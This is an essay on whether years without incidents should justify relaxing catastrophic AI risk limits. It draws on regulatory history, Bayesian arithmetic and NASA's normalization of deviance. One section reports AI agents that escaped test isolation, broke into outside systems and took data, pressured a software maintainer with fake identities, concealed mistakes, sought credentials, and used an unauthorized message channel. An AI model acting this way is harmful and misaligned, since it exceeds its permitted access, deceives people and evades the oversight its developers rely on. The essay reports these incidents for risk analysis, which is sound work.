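# Whether long incident-free periods should loosen catastrophic AI risk limits

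## What it means to loosen a risk limit because nothing has gone wrong

Some activities, such as running nuclear reactors and experimenting with dangerous pathogens, carry a small chance of killing a great many people. Many AI researchers now put the development of the most capable AI systems in the same class. The people who run or regulate such activities usually limit the danger they will accept, and they tend to tighten that limit after an accident. People disagree about whether to relax it again after years without one. The disagreement matters in practice for AI developers, who wrote their first limits only a few years ago and are already rewriting them.

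Part of the trouble is that people say "the limit" when they mean any of three things.

### Limit, estimate and safeguard

A *risk limit* is the highest chance of catastrophe, per year or per system, that a developer or regulator will accept. If the limit is one in 10,000 per year, an activity that stays exactly at it for a century has about a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe. Ten companies that each stay at that limit together run a risk of roughly one in 1,000 per year, so it matters whether the limit applies to a company, a system or a whole industry. Developers and regulators have to choose the limit. They can consider facts such as how many people would die, what the activity is worth and what other dangers the same people tolerate, but they can't derive the limit from testing the system.

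The *risk estimate* is the best current judgment of the actual chance of a catastrophe. Suppose the engineers who study an AI system put it at one in 20,000 per year. Better evidence could show that they are wrong. Evidence can't show that a limit is wrong in the same way, though people can argue that it is too strict or too lax.

A *safeguard* is a measure, such as access control or monitoring, that the developer must have in place to keep the risk under the limit. If the same engineers think the system would pose a risk of one in 4,000 per year without monitoring, then it meets the limit only because of the monitoring.

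OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for severe risks, states the company's limit in words. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", and for a model at the "Critical" threshold it also requires safeguards during development. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that staff write one report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards, and an internal advisory group then assesses the remaining risk. That assessment is the risk estimate, and "sufficiently minimized" is the limit. If OpenAI approved a model next year much like one it had held back this year, an outsider could not tell from this wording whether the company had lowered its estimate of the risk or had become willing to accept more of it.

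The wording matters beyond one firm. Twelve companies published frameworks of this kind after a 2024 summit in Seoul. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), new legislation increasingly relies on these frameworks to hold developers to account. The study grades the frameworks on criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

### Three acts that go by the name of loosening

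A regulator who moves the limit from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000 has decided to accept more risk. The AI system is exactly as dangerous as it was the day before. There can be good reasons for the decision: perhaps the system has turned out to be worth far more than anyone expected, in medicine say. A decade without a catastrophe is not such a reason. People who found a one-in-5,000 chance of disaster too high at the start of the decade have learned nothing from the quiet about how bad the disaster would be or how much they would mind it. (They may have learned about the benefits over the same ten years, but that is a different record.)

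Suppose instead that the limit stays the same and the engineers lower their risk estimate from one in 20,000 per system to one in 50,000. A company-wide limit of one in 10,000 then allows five such systems rather than two. By the best available judgment the total risk is no higher, although to a critic this looks like loosening because there is more of the dangerous activity. A clean record is directly relevant to this kind of change, because years of operation without a catastrophe are evidence about how often one happens, which is what the engineers are estimating.

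Dropping a safeguard is the step most easily confused with lowering the risk estimate, and there is always some pressure to do it because safeguards cost money. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power that it monitors. In the imaginary system, the estimated risk with monitoring has fallen from one in 20,000 to one in 50,000. Monitoring used to cut the risk by a factor of five, so a manager might reason that without it the risk would now be one in 10,000, just inside the limit. But that assumes the factor is still five. The engineers might equally conclude from the quiet years that the monitoring works better than they had thought, in which case removing it would return the risk to one in 4,000. The clean record is consistent with both explanations because the monitoring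 was running the whole time.

Records of how often the monitoring caught something real, or of what happened in trials without it, would help in deciding whether to remove it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robotics, gives the general rule that evidence about one configuration should not be presumed valid after a material change. That rule applies to removing a safeguard, which is a material change.

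The same difficulty arises on a larger scale in proposals for treaties to limit AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Finke uses the term "relaxation condition" for what must be true before the signatories raise the cap. Such a cap is a safeguard, although it would normally be called a limit. Finke argues that a good condition should capture whether the signatories have adequately addressed the risks since the agreement began. Years without incidents would be poor evidence of that, because a working cap would prevent incidents by keeping anyone from building the dangerous systems, even if no one had learned to build them safely.

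### Which event, and how many chances

A *clean record* is a period with no recorded event of the kind the limit guards against. It means little unless we also know the *exposure*, the amount of activity in which the event could have happened, measured in years, uses, flights or miles. For example, years in which no AI system was able to break into a computer network don't count toward the exposure for AI break-ins.

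A *precursor* is a less serious and more frequent event on the causal path to the catastrophe. On a twin-engine aircraft, the failure of one engine is a precursor to the failure of both. Precursors matter because catastrophes happen too rarely to provide enough data. An airline that has never lost both engines on a flight may have had many single-engine failures, which its engineers can use to help estimate the risk of losing both.

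Whether a record is clean therefore depends on which events are counted. An airline may have had no crashes but a worrying rise in engine failures, and it would be odd for its managers to cite only the crash record.

### The AI record in December 2026

AI is in roughly that position. As of December 2026, no AI system has caused a catastrophe, though there have been several serious incidents this year.

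In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with some of their safeguards reduced for the test. The models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. No human had directed them to do this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot".

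Later that month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during one of its own cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 such actions in 10 of the test's 122 runs, which covered seven models. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters against misuse, so no agent had to escape from anything. Its investigators found no resulting real-world harm, but in an October follow-up AISI (2026) described the episode as "still a serious incident".

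Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs in that test, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions, but they had only 44 runs among them, which is too few to tell whether they were safer, less capable or lucky.

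OpenAI twice stopped work over safety. On August 18 it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Its reasons included an accident (the Hugging Face incident) and early test evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyber capability.

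Then on September 20 an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot service on the live internet, although it was supposed to have only a stored copy of the web. The company stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) notes that the summer's security upgrades had proved insufficient. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, covers the return to frontier training with stronger containment.

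Anthropic did not do the same in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it argued that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehavior that might call for such a pause. AISI's test does not refute this claim, because the claim is about a system with its safeguards on and the test was run with the misuse filters off. The test does suggest caution about a model without them.

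The record of incidents also depends on who was looking and when they reported what they found. In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, in which models had, among other things, concealed mistakes, sought credentials without authorization or uploaded files to the public internet. The earliest dated from the previous October (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*), so a public record compiled in June would have shown fewer incidents than had occurred. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. Information also spread slowly within OpenAI. One team saw agents using an unauthorized message channel in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know the channel existed.

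OpenAI's phrase "warning shot" implies that these incidents are precursors in the sense that an engine failure is. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts are less impressed and think basic cyber controls could have prevented many of the incidents. AISI concedes that its own choices partly enabled what happened, because some of the tasks wrongly led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. It adds that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The experts may well be right about prevention, but an incident can be preventable and still be a precursor, as an engine failure can. The better reason for doubt is that nobody has yet traced how an agent loose on the internet could lead to a catastrophe in as much detail as engineers can trace how one dead engine leads to two. Until somebody does, it seems safer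 to count these incidents against the record than to leave them out, though how heavily to count them is a matter of judgment.

AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk when it tested earlier generations of models, and it says in its report that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved. This bears on loosening because the risk estimate went out of date while the practice stayed the same, without anyone raising a limit or dropping a safeguard.

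### The question

Many writers on disasters would say that a quiet period should not count as evidence of safety. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) describe how NASA treated each shuttle flight that returned safely as support for launching the next, until *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. They say that concluding safety from an absence of disaster is "a logically invalid inference", and they want developers to treat past deployments as "precedent rather than proof".

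A period without an accident, when one could have happened, is evidence of safety, though not proof. Anyone who would raise their estimate of the risk after an accident has to lower it, at least slightly, after such a period. Otherwise they would know in advance that their estimate could only go up, and they should have raised it already. The reduction may be tiny, and for very rare events a few quiet years hardly change the estimate.

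OpenAI's changes after July mostly concerned safeguards. The company added isolation and monitoring, demanded stronger evidence of good behavior during training, and stopped work while it did so. It did not announce that it would tolerate a smaller chance of catastrophe. Yet if an AI accident killed thousands of people, few would object to a government setting a stricter limit the following week, or ask it to explain whether it had changed its estimate of the risk or its tolerance for it. Would a long period without accidents also justify changing the limit, this time by loosening it?

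## Why limits tighten after accidents and seldom come down

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and started an enormous oil spill. Politicians called for stronger drilling rules, much as others had called for stronger financial rules after the 2008 crash. The economist Robin Hanson asked on his blog, Overcoming Bias, why people so rarely argue for weaker rules after a long stretch without a disaster.

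Hanson starts from the premise that humans make a big mistake in any activity every once in a while. If someone wants stronger rules after each disaster but never wants weaker ones after a quiet period, however long, the rules they favor can only get stronger. Hanson calls this a "regulation ratchet". Since more disasters are sure to come, this person already knows where the rules are heading and might as well strengthen them a great deal today. Hanson then asks how strong the rules would have to be before a long quiet period made the person want to weaken them. Anyone who can't imagine such a point apparently wants the maximum possible regulation, which probably means outlawing the activity. Hanson concludes that anyone who doesn't want that should rethink their refusal to loosen rules after quiet periods.

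Readers objected that governments deregulate all the time. Hanson clarified that he was not saying that regulation never weakens or that nothing else influences it. His claim was that many people treat a recent disaster as a reason to tighten rules, but don't treat the absence of one as a reason to loosen them. He called this "a clear bias", and allowed that opposite biases might counter it. Because his claim is about how people argue, examples of deregulation would not refute it.

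The term is older than Hanson's post. *Going by the book* (Bardach and Kagan, 1982), a study of why regulation becomes unreasonable, has a chapter titled "The Regulatory Ratchet".

### Whether quiet loosens rules

*Does Regulation Always Tighten?*, a reply to Hanson on the blog The Incidental Economist, accepts his logic but disputes the facts. It argues that rules weaken when an industry gains influence over its regulator, when an administration enforces them less strictly, or when their text isn't updated as technology changes.

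After Hanson's clarification, the same blogger's *The Regulation Ratchet, Revisited*, on The Incidental Economist, quoted a reader who thought regulators had relaxed banking rules before 2008 because there had been no true banking crisis since 1929. They loosened the limits on how much banks could borrow and widened the range of securities that could serve as collateral for short-term loans. The blogger adds another example, the 1999 repeal of the part of the Depression-era Glass-Steagall Act that kept commercial and investment banking apart. By then the economy had been calm for years, in a period economists later named the Great Moderation.

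The banking case shows that rules can be loosened in quiet times, but it is weaker evidence that the quiet caused the loosening. The period was less calm than the reader remembered, since the United States had a savings and loan crisis in the 1980s, and banks had their own reasons to want looser rules. The blogger admits that perhaps nobody ever cited the calm as a reason, though he would bet that somebody did. Hanson answered similar objections in the comments on Overcoming Bias, saying that periods of deregulation happen but "are usually not argued for on the basis of a lack of recent disasters".

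Both of them could be right. Quiet may loosen rules by drawing public attention elsewhere, while the people who do the loosening give other reasons for it. The economist Joshua Aizenman describes how this works in finance. Everyone can see what regulation costs, but nobody can see a crisis that it prevented or say who was spared. The better the regulator performs, the less demand there is for its services, until underregulation brings on the next crisis. (A long calm can also make people careless inside an organization whose rules have not changed, which is a separate problem.)

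If regulators loosen rules by citing the burden on industry rather than a clean record, there is no reason to expect them to loosen the rules by the right amount, because they don't have to say how long the record is or what it shows.

People do sometimes loosen a rule openly and for good reason. The reader who brought up banking worked in medicine. Some techniques in his specialty had become much safer, so patients needed less monitoring, and he and his colleagues dropped some of the rules requiring it.

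### What could hold a rule in place

A regulator who relaxes a rule takes a personal risk. If an accident follows, investigators will find the signed decision on file, even if it had nothing to do with the accident. If no accident follows, the benefit is a small saving spread over many companies, and few people will thank the regulator. Bennear (2017), in *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret*, uses "policy regret" for the feeling after a crisis that officials should have known about the problem and corrected it in advance, and says it tends to come with an impulse toward major reform. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, a congressional inquiry found that engineers had designed the New Orleans levees for "standard" hurricanes and not for the most severe ones. People don't feel the same regret about a rule that was too strict for 20 years.

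Accidents are also vivid. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that some highly publicized air crashes cause a loss of public confidence that the technical facts don't justify. The resulting political pressure brings an atmosphere of crisis management to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which interferes with other safety work. On this account, the public overreacts to the accident itself, which is a different mistake from ignoring the incident-free period that follows.

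A firm that has already bought equipment and trained staff to comply with a rule saves much less from repeal than it would have saved if the rule had never existed, and repeal may help new competitors that haven't paid. I would therefore expect an industry to fight harder against a new rule than for the removal of an old one. I know of no clean test of this, but large companies don't always want rules removed. In March 2026, the US government proposed cutting the bonds that offshore producers must post for dismantling their rigs. The proposal would undo a 2024 rule that some major producers had supported, according to Bikales (2026), in *Interior proposes rolling back bonding requirements for offshore oil and gas*.

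The last obstacle is procedure. To repeal a federal rule, a US agency generally has to go through the same steps as to make one, with a published proposal, public comments, an economic analysis and often a lawsuit. Ruhl and Salzman (2003), in *Mozart and the Red Queen*, collected the results of attempts to shrink government. The Reagan administration, despite its reputation for deregulation, ended four regulatory programs in eight years. The first Bush administration tried to eliminate 246 small items and succeeded with eight. Florida's agencies repealed more than 5,000 rules in the 1990s at their governor's urging, and immediately began writing hundreds more. An Illinois law required agencies to review every rule at least once every five years, but they had not completed a review in over a decade. Many of the federal items were grants and projects, so these results show how hard it is to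 remove anything from government, but they are weak evidence about safety rules in particular.

But procedure also slows tightening. The US agency for car safety, created in 1966 to force carmakers to adopt new technology, lost so often in court that by the mid-1980s it had largely given up writing rules and turned to recalling defective cars. Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, call the years from 1987 to 2002 the "ice age" of its rulemaking, and think its deference to industry over airbags may well have led to deaths. Scholars disagree about how many other agencies retreated from rulemaking in this way. Opponents of regulation long supported such procedural hurdles, as the Cato Institute's *Embracing Ossification* recounts, but the same hurdles impeded the administration that took office in 2017 wanting to deregulate.

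Slow procedure alone would therefore make rules hard to tighten and hard to loosen. It produces a ratchet only when something else pushes harder in one direction, as a disaster does. Congress and the public will force a new rule through the process after 11 deaths, but nobody feels the same urgency to loosen one after ten years without an accident. Ruhl and Salzman note that even the procedural hurdles, probably the strongest check on the growth of rules, at best slow it down. They quote Bardach and Kagan's similar remark that Congress had mostly tried to prevent new protective rules and had left the existing ones alone.

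### How US aviation regulators respond to crashes

It is hard to measure how accidents affect rules, because nobody can observe the rules a government would have made without the accident. US aviation comes close to solving this problem. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil crash and recommends safety measures without regard to cost. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to weigh costs against benefits and may reject the recommendations. The NTSB then grades the FAA's response as acceptable or unacceptable. This process produces a long list of possible rules that doesn't depend much on the state of the economy, and a record of which ones the FAA adopted.

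In a draft paper with preliminary results, *Is Regulatory Rulemaking State-Contingent?*, Barrage (2014) applied a statistical model to 3,953 of these recommendations. The FAA responded acceptably to 80.5% of them. In an analysis of 33 annual totals, each additional 100 deaths in air crashes was associated with a rise of about 2.6 percentage points in the share of that year's recommendations that eventually got an acceptable response. An additional 100 deaths the year before was associated with a rise of about 1.8 points. The NTSB takes about a year on average to issue a recommendation after a crash, so the deaths in a given year will often come from crashes other than the ones that prompted that year's recommendations. That would suggest that the FAA becomes more receptive to recommendations in general after a year with many deaths, not just to those about the latest crash.

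Barrage was mainly interested in the effect of the economy. When the airline industry's growth rate was eight percentage points higher, a typical swing, the share of acceptable responses the following year was about two to three points higher. A hundred deaths had a similar effect, so a rule's date is a poor guide to why an agency adopted it.

The study doesn't settle whether there is a ratchet. The model assumes that a fall in deaths lowers the share by as much as an equal rise in deaths increases it, so it could not have detected a one-way response. The share also measures only how readily the FAA adds new measures. Under the model, the FAA would still adopt most of what the NTSB recommends in a year with no deaths, though slightly less than otherwise, so the rules would tighten more slowly but not loosen. Barrage also counted airworthiness directives, the FAA's orders to fix unsafe conditions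 on aircraft, and found no sign that the agency issued more of them after deadlier years.

The FAA can also resist tightening a rule for years. Since 2008 the NTSB has urged it to require ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions that nearby aircraft broadcast. After a midair collision in Alaska in 2019, the NTSB asked for it on commuter and charter flights. The FAA eventually replied that its current requirements "adequately address the needs of aviation safety", and repeated this in 2024, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. In January 2025 a midair collision in Washington killed 67 people. The NTSB responded with 50 recommendations and in February 2026 was already objecting to efforts to weaken them. The rule did not loosen from 2008 to 2025, but the absence of a large enough accident helped keep it from tightening, so an account of how incident-free periods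 affect safety has to include rules that were never adopted.

### Offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon

The rules that followed the 2010 explosion have since been loosened, then tightened, and will be loosened again if a pending proposal succeeds. After several rounds of emergency and interim measures, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates US offshore drilling, issued its main response, the well control rule, in April 2016. Its 342 provisions covered matters such as well design, cementing and the blowout preventer, the stack of valves meant to seal a well when the crew loses control of it. The rule put into effect many recommendations from the investigations of the disaster (Federal Register, 2016).

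BSEE eased the 2016 rule three years later. Its *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2019) changed 71 provisions, about a fifth of the total. The agency dropped some detailed requirements for monitoring wells in real time, added a 21-day interval for testing blowout preventers, and let independent third parties do checks previously reserved for organizations it had approved. Harvard EELP's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*, a tracker of the rule's history, mentions reports that the agency had already granted 1,700 waivers when it revised the rule.

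BSEE gave several reasons for changing the rule. It was under presidential and departmental orders to reduce burdens on energy production. Operators had complained that some provisions cost a lot and added little safety. Technology had improved, and three years of applying the rule had exposed errors and ambiguities. The agency also checked its changes against 424 recommendations from 26 reports on the disaster and said that it had contradicted none of them. BSEE maintained that the provisions it removed had been doing little for safety, so neither the acceptable risk nor the actual risk would change. It did not base its case on the nine years without another Deepwater Horizon.

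In August 2023, under a new administration and with no new disaster, BSEE tightened the rule again. BSEE's *Interior Department Finalizes Well Control Rule to Strengthen Offshore Safety Standards* (2023) says the 2019 version "weakened certain safety provisions". Companies now had to begin investigating a failed blowout preventer within 90 days and send the data to BSEE as well as to a designated third party. The agency cited incident data on blowout preventers among its reasons. This was at least the right kind of evidence, because a preventer failing a test is a precursor to a blowout.

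In February 2026, after another change of administration, BSEE proposed to extend the 90 days to 120 and to drop the duplicate reports. The Federal Register (2026) puts the industry-wide savings at $434,412 over ten years. The proposal again cites a presidential order and the burden on operators. The government also proposed this year to ease a 2016 rule on Arctic drilling, which regulators wrote largely in response to trouble during Shell's 2012 campaign there. Offshore's *US Interior Department proposes updates to Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule* lists much the same reasons: burden, better technology and experience with the rule.

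These cases count against the idea that rules written after a disaster are never loosened. They support Hanson's narrower claim, because the officials who eased the rules did not give the clean record as a prominent reason, though they may still have relied on it. It is hard to imagine any administration easing well control rules in 2011, while oil was still washing up on beaches. But the timing of the changes fits elections better than anything that happened on a rig. The Cato Institute's *Repealing Rules* also found, decades ago, that agencies are most likely to repeal a rule after a change of personnel, and that new officials may reverse a policy even without new information.

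### Why the steps up are bigger than the steps down

Suppose people tighten limits after accidents but refuse to loosen them after quiet periods. Whether this is a mistake depends on how much an accident or a quiet period should change the risk estimate. We can work that out with a small example.

A regulator doesn't know whether a drilling regime is dangerous, with a 10% chance of an accident each year, or safe, with a 1% chance. She thinks the two equally likely, so her risk estimate is the average, 5.5% a year. Of 1,000 regimes like this one, 500 would be dangerous and have about 50 accidents in a year, and 500 would be safe and have about five. Of the 55 regimes with an accident, 50 are dangerous, so an accident should raise her probability of danger from 50% to 91%. Of the 945 quiet regimes, 450 are dangerous, so a quiet year should lower it to 47.6%. Ten quiet years would lower it to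 28%.

The accident raises her estimate by 41 points, while the quiet year lowers it by only 2.4. She is still unbiased, because before the year begins she expects a 5.5% chance of ending at 91% and a 94.5% chance of ending at 47.6%, and the weighted average is exactly 50%, her starting estimate. If the average were any different, she would already have reason to change that estimate.

The rule can be written in one line. Let *p* be today's estimate, *q* the chance of an accident, *a* the estimate after an accident and *b* the estimate after quiet. Then

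*q* × (*a* − *p*) = (1 − *q*) × (*p* − *b*)

The left side is the rise multiplied by its probability, and the right side is the fall multiplied by its probability. When accidents are rare, *q* is small, so a large rise balances a very small fall. The rarer accidents are, the larger a perfectly consistent person's rises will be compared with their falls.

For catastrophes the relevant chances are much smaller than 10%. The right-hand column below repeats the example for a regime that has either a 1% or a 0.01% chance of an accident each year.

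| | 10% or 1% a year | 1% or 0.01% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the regime is dangerous: at the start | 50% | 50% |
| after one accident | 91% | 99% |
| after one quiet year | 47.6% | 49.8% |
| after ten quiet years | 28% | 47.5% |
| Risk estimate per year: at the start | 5.5% | 0.505% |
| after one accident | 9.2% | 0.99% |
| after ten quiet years | 3.5% | 0.48% |
| Quiet years needed to cancel one accident | about 24 | about 463 |

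In the right-hand column, a decade without an accident lowers the risk estimate only from 0.505% to 0.48%, because even a dangerous regime would get through ten years without one nine times out of ten. A regulator who left her rules alone after that decade would be ignoring only this small change, though her inaction might look like the ratchet at work.

### From estimates to rules

Hanson's argument has another gap, because the balance applies to estimates and not to rules. If the first regime's risk limit were 6% a year (absurdly high, but it keeps the numbers simple), the starting estimate of 5.5% would be under it. An accident would raise the estimate to 9.2%, and the regulator would have to demand a new safeguard. A quiet year would lower it to 5.3%, and she would have nothing to do. So her rules could tighten or stay the same next year but couldn't loosen, even though her estimates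 balance perfectly. She would also have no reason to act on Hanson's suggestion that she might as well demand the safeguard today, because the regime is still within the limit.

If the accident does happen and she adds the safeguard, how long she should keep it depends on how well it works. If it has no effect on the chance of an accident, about 22 quiet years will bring the estimate back under 6%, and she can remove it. If it cuts the chance of an accident to a fifth in either kind of regime, she would need about 114 quiet years to justify removing it. Quiet years are then likely whether or not the underlying activity is dangerous, so they are much weaker evidence of what would happen without the safeguard. One of Hanson's commenters made this point by saying that he had never blown a head gasket in his car but was not going to stop changing the oil. This makes Aizenman's paradox look worse,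 since public demand for a safeguard falls during the kind of quiet that a good safeguard produces.

Accidents also teach people things they could not have acted on earlier. Before 2010 a regulator could have decided to be stricter about offshore drilling in general, but could not have written most of the 424 recommendations, because investigators had not yet analyzed the failure. A rule that fixes a newly discovered flaw should usually stay in force through the accident-free period that follows, because the flaw would return without it. Such rules accumulate over decades without anyone reasoning badly. They need not add up to a ban, since each one makes the next accident less likely and leaves fewer flaws to find.

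### When Hanson's charge holds

The charge does hold against anyone whom no number of quiet years would persuade. Over a century, a regime that really has a 1% chance of an accident each year will have about one accident and 99 quiet years. The accident multiplies the odds of danger by ten. Each quiet year divides them by only 1.1, but 99 of them divide the odds by about 12,500. A regulator who began at even odds and counted both the accident and the quiet years would end the century with odds of about 1,250 to one that the regime was safe. A regulator who counted only the accident would end with odds of ten to one that it was dangerous, and the error would grow with every further accident.

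It also holds when people tighten limits after an accident that is only weak evidence of danger. A regulator who was 99% sure that the regime was safe, perhaps after decades of data, should still be about 91% sure after one accident, since even safe regimes have them occasionally. If she doubles the safeguards anyway, she is responding to news coverage or fear of blame. Quiet years need not reverse that tightening, because the evidence never justified it.

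The case is harder when a government lowers the risk limit itself after a disaster because it has learned how terrible such a disaster is. A decade without incidents doesn't change what it learned. But some disasters turn out less terrible than people had feared, and if officials never raise the limit after those, they can't be responding only to what they have learned about the harm.

For AI, the strength of the charge of bias depends on which event people are counting. If the event is a catastrophe with about a one in 10,000 chance each year, a few years without one lower the estimated risk too little to act on, so refusing to loosen limits is no sign of bias. But a record without escapes from test environments could build up quickly, because developers run models in them constantly. A company that tightened its controls after one escape should be able to say how many runs without another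 would persuade it to ease them.

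## How quiet periods weaken vigilance

An organization can become less careful without changing any of its rules. The written risk limit may still be one in 10,000 a year, with the same required safeguards, but after a long quiet period staff skip checks and accept results that would once have worried them. Nobody proposes or approves this change, so outsiders have no chance to object. The actual risk can rise past the limit while the official estimate stays the same or even falls.

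The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls it *normalization of deviance* when departures from a safety standard come to seem normal because nothing bad has followed. Her *System Effects* traces how this happened twice at NASA, before the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003.

Vaughan expected to find misconduct, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The official report on *Challenger* seemed to her to describe "amoral, calculating managers", but when she read the underlying documents in the National Archives, she found people who consistently followed a clear decision procedure.

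### How NASA got used to damaged seals

The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. On the second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one ring. Nobody reported this at the top-level review before the next flight.

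By the original specification, any erosion meant that the joint was not working as designed. The engineers analyzed the damage and concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and the shuttle flew again. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) treats this first acceptance as the turning point. From then on, engineers compared new damage with what the shuttle had already survived instead of with the specification, which allowed none. If the next flight came back with similar damage, they took this as evidence that the joint was behaving as predicted. If the damage was worse, they added it to their body of experience, which the Board likens to "an elastic waistband", and the range of acceptable damage grew.

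Small steps of this kind add up quickly. Suppose reviewers accept anything up to 20% worse than the worst damage so far. After ten such steps, they would be accepting about six times the damage they first accepted, without ever approving anything much worse than the last case.

The deepest erosion found on a primary ring in that type of joint, on any booster NASA recovered, was from the second shuttle flight. Because the engineers had accepted the worst case first, they could regard later erosion there as ordinary. But after a launch in January 1985, which followed three exceptionally cold nights, they found that gas had got past the primary ring and reached the backup. They realized they needed data on how cold affected the rings, but getting it stayed a low priority because the backup ring was undamaged and such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida.

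The cold became an issue again a year later, when Thiokol's engineers advised against launching *Challenger* below 53°F. It was 36°F at liftoff. The engineers could not persuade the managers, partly because the earlier decision that the cold was not urgent had left them without test data on cold and erosion.

Vaughan explains why the successful flights were so convincing. After a flight with damage, the next one often had less or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. The worst cases seemed too unusual to happen again, while the common ones became routine. Everyone at NASA knew about the erosion, but senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for their analysis, so each review tended to confirm the last one.

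NASA grounded the shuttle for other faults, such as a cracked fuel duct, sometimes for months, when engineers could see how a fault might destroy it. Vigilance slipped on ambiguous problems, where a safe landing seemed to show that the fault was not dangerous. Foam insulation breaking off the fuel tank was another such problem. NASA's managers had budgeted for replacing damaged heat tiles before the shuttle flew, so the agency treated foam strikes as a maintenance problem from the first flight. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit a booster, and managers classified the strike as less serious than earlier ones of its kind. Two flights later foam hit *Columbia*'s wing. NASA had never tested what foam would do to a wing's front edge.

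### Why the drift has a direction

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how an organization can drift even when its staff see nothing wrong, whereas Vaughan's cycle begins with a visible problem.

Rasmussen, a safety researcher, describes work as movement within three boundaries. Crossing one bankrupts the firm, crossing another makes the workload unbearable, and crossing the third makes the work unsafe. People constantly try small variations in how they do a job, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. Managers press them to cut costs, and workers look for ways to save effort, so the work tends to move toward the safety boundary. People notice the savings at once but may not learn where that boundary is until they cross it.

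Backup systems make this worse by hiding the damage. Suppose a plant has three independent safeguards, each of which fails one time in 100, and needs them once a week. All three would fail together about once in 19,000 years. If one stopped working altogether, the other two would fail together about once in 190 years. The risk would be 100 times higher, but the staff would probably still see no accidents for the rest of their careers, and some of them may reasonably question whether the missing safeguard was needed.

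Several departments can make this mistake at once. Rasmussen attributes the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, in Belgium, to separate decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking. Each person making them was trying to save time or money in their own part of the business, and none could see how much safety margin the others had already used up.

Vaughan shows why each step looked reasonable to the people who took it, and Rasmussen gives a reason why most of the steps go in the same direction. His model also explains why a quiet period matters even if nobody draws any conclusion from it. Safety campaigns counter the pressure to cut costs and effort, but only while they last. An accident counters that pressure more strongly than any campaign, and a quiet period has no accidents.

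Rasmussen thinks it may be safer to work close to a boundary that everyone can see than to demand an excessive margin that will erode unpredictably. People tend to use up extra margin, as drivers may do when they get better brakes. If a regulator responds to drift by making the limits much stricter, the added margin could therefore erode too.

*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a later computer simulation that includes Rasmussen's pressures and reproduces the drift. The result shows that the theory is coherent, but only studies of people can show whether they really behave this way.

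### Near-misses that pass for successes

A *near-miss* is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but by luck did not. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that organizations learn little from near-misses because managers count them as successes. In their study, students and NASA staff evaluated managers whose projects had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck, and rated the lucky managers much like the successful ones.

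In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data about failures in a computer exercise. The group that also read a paragraph about past near-misses made riskier choices. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel, and propose that the near-misses lowered the felt risk.

Feeling safer after a near-miss can be reasonable. Someone who knows nothing about the odds should take a little comfort from every flight that lands. But the people in this experiment already had the failure data, so a few near-misses gave them little reason to change their minds. A near-miss can also be bad news, because it may reveal a way of failing that nobody had thought of, as when hot gas reached the backup ring in 1985. A computer exercise in which nobody can die is only a rough guide to how engineers behave before a launch.

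The effect also depends on how people interpret the event. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur, whereas seeing it as a disaster that almost happened can lead them to take fewer.

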